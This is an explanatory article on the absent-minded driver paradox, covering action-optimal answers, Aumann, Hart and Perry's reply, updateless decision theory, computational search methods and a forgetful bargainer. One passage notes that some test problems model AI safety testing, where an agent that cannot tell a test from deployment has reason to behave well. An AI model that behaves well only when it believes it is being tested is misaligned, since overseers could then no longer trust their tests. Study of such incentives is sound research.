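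They again maximise the average payoff over visits, which counts each trip past X twice. This average equals 2U(p)/(1 + p), where U(p) is the expected payoff before the trip, so it can rise simply because there are fewer visits. Switching from 2/3 to 0.53 lowers the total earned on 900 trips from 1,200 to about 1,148, but raises the average because the number of visits falls from 1,500 to about 1,375. Even if the driver received the trip's payoff once for every intersection he visited, he would earn 2U(p) per trip, so 2/3 would still be best. This objection seems decisive against 0.53 for a driver who cares about how his trips turn out.

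### An experiment on forgetful drivers

Deck and Sarangi tried to make people absent-minded by dividing their attention. They gave 54 people, mainly students, handheld computers in busy places such as a student union. In each of 30 five-second rounds, participants decided whether to leave or stay on a simple road map and also matched a letter for money. They saw each map twice, once for each exit. In a memory test afterwards, they averaged 7.53 correct answers out of 14, little better than guessing. On a map with the driver's payoffs raised by one, 65% left at the first exit and 22% stayed to the end. Participants later made a single choice for both exits on the same map, without time pressure, and 54% chose to stay although they had earlier left at the first exit. Deck and Sarangi conclude that many people experienced the paradox. However, 64% also left at the first exit on a map that paid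 2 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 4 at the end, where even someone who thought they were equally likely to be at either exit would do better to stay. Some people may therefore have left early simply because they were trying to reach the highest payoff on the map.

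## Several consistent answers, and choosing the policy directly

The driver's best plan always passes the one-visit test, but a worse plan can pass it too. Aumann and colleagues gave an example in their reply, with three identical intersections, X, Y and Z. Leaving at X pays 7, leaving at Y pays 0, leaving at Z pays 22, and driving past all three pays 2. If the driver continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff before the trip is

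U(p) = 7(1 − p) + 0 × p(1 − p) + 22p²(1 − p) + 2p³ = 7 − 7p + 22p² − 20p³.

He would most like to leave at Z, but to do that he has to continue twice and then leave. The chance of this is at most 4/27, when p = 2/3. His best plan is to leave at the first intersection he reaches, which gives him 7 for certain.

### Three answers on one road

The slope of U is

−7 + 44p − 60p² = −60(p − 7/30)(p − 1/2).

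The slope is negative when p is below 7/30, positive between 7/30 and 1/2, and negative again above 1/2. The expected gain from continuing at a single visit has the same sign. So if the driver continues at the other intersections with a probability below 7/30 or above 1/2, he should leave at this one, and if the probability is between those values, he should continue. At exactly 7/30 or 1/2 he is indifferent. His best choice here can therefore match his behaviour elsewhere when p is 0, 7/30 or 1/2, and all three values are action-optimal.

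| p | Expected payoff at the start | Expected payoff at an intersection | Shape of U at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | Highest value, at the edge of the range |
| 7/30 | about 6.31 | about 6.37 | Local minimum |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | 50/7, about 7.14 | Local maximum |

The driver passes the test at p = 7/30 even though it is a local minimum of U. The slope of U is zero there, just as it is at a local maximum, so changing p at a single visit makes no difference to him on average. He would do better if he changed p slightly, in either direction, at all three intersections.

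The last row of the table is more awkward for the reply. With p = 1/2, the driver visits X on every trip, Y on half of them and Z on a quarter, so at an intersection he believes he is at X, Y or Z with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The rest of the trip is worth 6.5 to him at X, 6 at Y and 12 at Z. The weighted average is 50/7, which is more than the 7 he gets by always leaving. So it seems that a driver who planned to leave at once should switch to tossing a fair coin when he reaches the first intersection.

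### Coordinating with oneself

Aumann, Hart and Perry answer that the driver cannot pick among the three values on the road, because he can coordinate his actions only before he sets out, when he should choose p = 0. If he chose 1/2 or 7/30 by mistake, he should stick to it, since changing it at just one intersection gains him nothing. If he chose some other value, or made no plan, they say only that he will have "some hard thinking to do".

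The argument comes from games between separate people. Everyone driving on the right would be as stable as everyone driving on the left, but when everyone drives on the left, no single motorist can bring about the switch, even if it would be better. Custom determines which arrangement people follow, and the plan the absent-minded driver made in the bar likewise determines which consistent answer he follows.

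dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, a blog post on the reply, finds this ad hoc. Separate people who face several stable outcomes may well all pick the one that pays them most, so it is unclear why absent-mindedness should stop one person from doing so. The post also treats the driver's expected payoff at an intersection as fallacious, because it depends on the probability of being at X.

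But for a driver who has a plan, the reply needs no special rule about absent-mindedness. If he always leaves at the other intersections, he knows that he is at X. Tossing a coin there would give him 7 half the time. The other half, he would go on to Y, leave there and get 0, so his average would be 3.5. The figure of 50/7 applies instead to a driver who has been tossing coins all along and so may already have reached Z, where his prospects are good.

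The objection is stronger for a driver who has no plan and must choose one on the road. He could arrive at either 0 or 1/2, and he can be sure that he reasons the same way at every intersection. He needs a reason to prefer 0, even though 1/2 has the higher expected payoff given his beliefs on the road.

JBlack, a commenter who replied to dadadarren, supplies one. The payoff at an intersection is an average over decision points, but the driver collects his payoff once per trip. If he tosses a coin at each intersection (p = 1/2), then out of 800 trips, on average 400 end at X, 200 at Y, 100 at Z and 100 at the end of the road. He earns 2,800 + 0 + 2,200 + 200 = 5,200, whereas always leaving at X would have earned 5,600. The average over visits is higher with the coin because it counts each 22 three times, once for each intersection on the way, and each 7 only once. If someone paid the driver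 the trip's payoff at every intersection he visited, tossing the coin would earn him 12.5 a trip and always leaving at X only 7.

JBlack's own example has a thousand intersections. Leaving at the first pays $100, leaving at the second pays nothing, leaving at any later one pays $101, and driving past them all pays nothing. A driver who continues with probability 0.98 averages $99.00 per trip, a dollar less than one who always leaves at the first intersection, but his average over visits to intersections is $100.92. dadadarren agrees that tossing the coin would be a mistake on the three-exit road, but blames the use of location probabilities as such. JBlack thinks such probabilities can be sound and that the error is using them to maximise the wrong average. JBlack's diagnosis seems better, because the same error is possible without any uncertainty about location. If a bus company asked passengers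 how full their bus was and averaged the answers, it would overestimate how full its average bus is, because fuller buses carry more of the people it asks.

### Updateless decision theory

A driver who needs the calculation from the bar to choose between the answers might as well use it from the beginning. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, takes this approach. An agent using UDT follows the policy that was best by its prior probabilities, without first updating on where it finds itself.

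Applying UDT means writing the whole trip as a short computer program that calls the driver's policy at each intersection. For the original road with two exits, the program first gives the policy a random number, which stands for the driver's coin. If the policy returns "leave", the payoff is 0. If it returns "continue", the program calls the same policy again with a fresh random number, and the payoff is 4 for "leave" and 1 for "continue". The policy's only input is the random number, so it can't treat the second call differently from the first. If the policy returns "continue" with probability p, the average payoff is 4p − 3p², and the best policy returns "leave" for one third of the possible numbers. The three-exit road needs a program with up to three calls, and the best policy there always returns "leave".

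At an intersection, the driver remembers this result or works it out again, and acts on it without considering how likely he is to be at X. Supporters of UDT count this as an advantage over action-optimality, which requires a belief about location and a more complicated calculation. Even then, action-optimality can give several answers, only one of which is right. It can also give none, as it does for the driver without a coin, who continues under UDT.

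UDT also avoids a question that Schwarz raises, as does Yudkowsky in *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, about how an indifferent driver on the original road comes to use exactly 2/3. Causal decision theorists have a general answer, developed for a problem called Death in Damascus. A man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in whichever of two cities Death has predicted he will visit. As soon as he leans towards one city, he has a reason to prefer the other, so he settles on the probabilities at which neither city looks better. The driver would likewise settle on 2/3 because it is the only probability he has no reason to change. Yudkowsky reports this rule with some scepticism, since it requires an agent to prefer one option among many that it values equally. A UDT driver doesn't have to do this, because he compares policies for the whole trip and 2/3 is strictly better than any other.

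### The case for reasoning on the road

Defenders of Aumann and colleagues say that this criticism misreads them, because they never gave up the plan made in the bar. Their second example, the defenders add, shows why the driver should prefer that plan to the other action-optimal choices. On this reading, action-optimality was meant only to explain how to reason at an intersection if one insists on reasoning there.

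That is right about their conclusion, but it is difficult to reconcile with the remark about hard thinking. A driver without a plan could do the sum he would have done in the bar, which is easier than the one-visit calculation. He reasons the same way at every intersection, which is the reply's second observation, so he can be confident that he does that sum at each one and gets the same result. He does not have to believe that he controls his other choices. He can expect to leave at the other intersections, and then leaving is also the best he can do here. So the coordination does not really have to happen before he starts.

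Another argument for action-stage reasoning is that people learn things on the way. Suppose the driver first comes to a junction with a billboard showing the day's menu at his favourite restaurant. He turns right if he likes the menu and left if he does not, and either road then takes him past two intersections that look the same as those on the other road. Once he has acted on the menu, a calculation made at the start of the trip might seem out of date.

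But a policy can specify what to do for each menu. Before he leaves, the driver can work out which way to turn in either case and what p to use afterwards, with a separate p for each menu if he will still remember which one he saw. The best such plan also passes the one-visit test at each information set, so nothing he reads on the billboard gives him a reason to abandon it. The argument does show that using UDT takes a lot of work in advance, because the driver has to list everything he might learn, with its probability. If he leaves a possibility off the list, he cannot just look up the answer when it arises.

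Some people who accept UDT's answers still want a rule that both makes the right choices and makes sense of what the driver believes. dadadarren denies that "I am at X" can have a probability, because on many trips the driver is at both X and Y. He adds that the expected payoff at an intersection plays no role in the reply, since the best plan comes out ahead whatever that payoff is. But the frequency of visits to X can be measured, and Aumann and colleagues used their example of a forgetful passenger to show that it gives the fair price of a ticket on sale at every intersection. The driver can therefore have a meaningful belief about where he is without needing it to choose his exit.

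### When the other visit is a copy

The reply's theorem generalizes from the driver to any agent that acts only on what it currently observes and has no memory of earlier moves. If the agent weights each situation it might be in by the expected number of visits, every policy that UDT recommends also satisfies causal decision theory at each visit. The proof is the same as for the driver.

This covers some problems in which UDT and causal decision theory normally disagree. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory usually recommends taking both boxes, since the contents are already fixed.

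Now suppose the predictor makes its prediction by running an exact copy of the agent, and the copy cares about what the original wins. The agent cannot tell whether it is the copy or the original, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. If it is the copy, taking only the closed box puts $1 million in it. If it is the original, taking only the closed box forgoes $1,000. The expected gain is (1,000,000 − 1,000)/2, or $499,500, so causal decision theory now recommends taking only the closed box, as UDT does. The two theories agree here because the agent might be the copy. If the predictor relied on a personality test instead, the agent would know it was the original, and causal decision theory would again recommend taking both boxes.

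### Finding the answers by computer

With a single information set and two actions, one can plot U and read off the highest point. With many information sets, U becomes a polynomial in many variables, and Tewolde and colleagues (2026) explain that finding its maximum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. It is NP-hard even to decide whether some strategy reaches a given payoff, within a fixed margin of error. Researchers therefore often look instead for a CDT equilibrium, a strategy that can't be improved by deviating at a single visit. These equilibria are the first-order optima of U, the points where no small change improves the payoff to a first approximation.

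The usual way to find such a point is to start at some p and keep moving in the direction that increases U. On the three-exit road, small steps lead to 1/2 from any p above 7/30 and to 0 from any p below it. A search that started at a random p would therefore end at 1/2, the inferior answer, about 77% of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues compared search methods on 61 test problems, the largest of which had millions of decision points and outcomes. Gradient descent, the standard method, moves the strategy along the slope of U by a step whose size the user must set. Regret matching needs no step size. It keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the strategy in use, then plays the actions in proportion to their positive totals. One variant resets negative totals to zero in every round. For comparison, the researchers also ran Gurobi, a commercial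 program that looks for the true maximum.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive form of gradient descent | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching with resets | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Regret matching clearly beat plain gradient descent and was often much faster. On a problem with about four million nodes, regret matching with resets took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. AMSGrad converged most often, but the researchers tried 27 combinations of settings for it on each problem and kept the one that converged best.

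The payoff an agent loses by settling for a CDT equilibrium varies by problem. On the problems reported in detail, whenever Gurobi finished, the other methods had also found the true maximum. On a randomly generated problem with about 24,000 nodes, Gurobi found a strategy worth 0.72 before running out of time, while regret matching converged to one worth 0.66. The paper also constructs a problem on which gradient descent and regret matching end up arbitrarily far below the best payoff.

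Some of the test problems model the safety testing of AI systems. A developer runs an agent in simulation, possibly several times, and deploys it only if it behaves well each time. An agent that cannot tell a test from deployment is therefore in much the same position as the driver and has a reason to behave well throughout.

### A bargainer who loses track of the deadline

With more than one person, several consistent answers can remain even if everyone plans ahead, because each person's best policy depends on the others'. Wittbrodt studies a bargaining example. A proposer has a fixed number of days to offer one of two deals, her favourite or the respondent's, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed by the end of the last day. The respondent cannot tell the days apart. Following Aumann, Hart and Perry, Wittbrodt has the respondent choose his best response to each offer while taking his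 own later responses as fixed.

Wittbrodt proves that the respondent then behaves exactly as if he had committed before the talks to accepting with the same probability every day. If he had perfect recall, he would accept anything on the last day, and the proposer would get her favourite deal immediately. Without perfect recall, there are three kinds of equilibrium when both sides are patient enough. In the first, the proposer still gets her favourite deal immediately. In the second, she concedes immediately because she expects him to refuse that deal. In the third, she holds out until the last day and then sometimes concedes, while he accepts her favourite deal with some probability whenever she offers it.

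Suppose there are two days, each side gets 3 from its favourite deal and 1 from the other's, and waiting costs nothing. In the third equilibrium, the respondent accepts the proposer's favourite deal with probability 1/3. On the last day, the proposer is therefore indifferent between conceding, for a sure 1, and holding out for a one-in-three chance of 3. She holds out that day with probability 0.6. When the respondent is offered the proposer's favourite deal, he believes it is the first day with probability 5/7. Refusing is worth 1.4 to him on the first day and nothing on the last, so it is worth 1 on average, the same as accepting.

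The respondent averages about 1.27 in this equilibrium, compared with 1 if he could keep track of the days. He does better because his refusals are credible even on the last day, when accepting would be better for him if he knew the date. But two thirds of first offers fail, and in 4 cases out of 15 the two sides never reach a deal.
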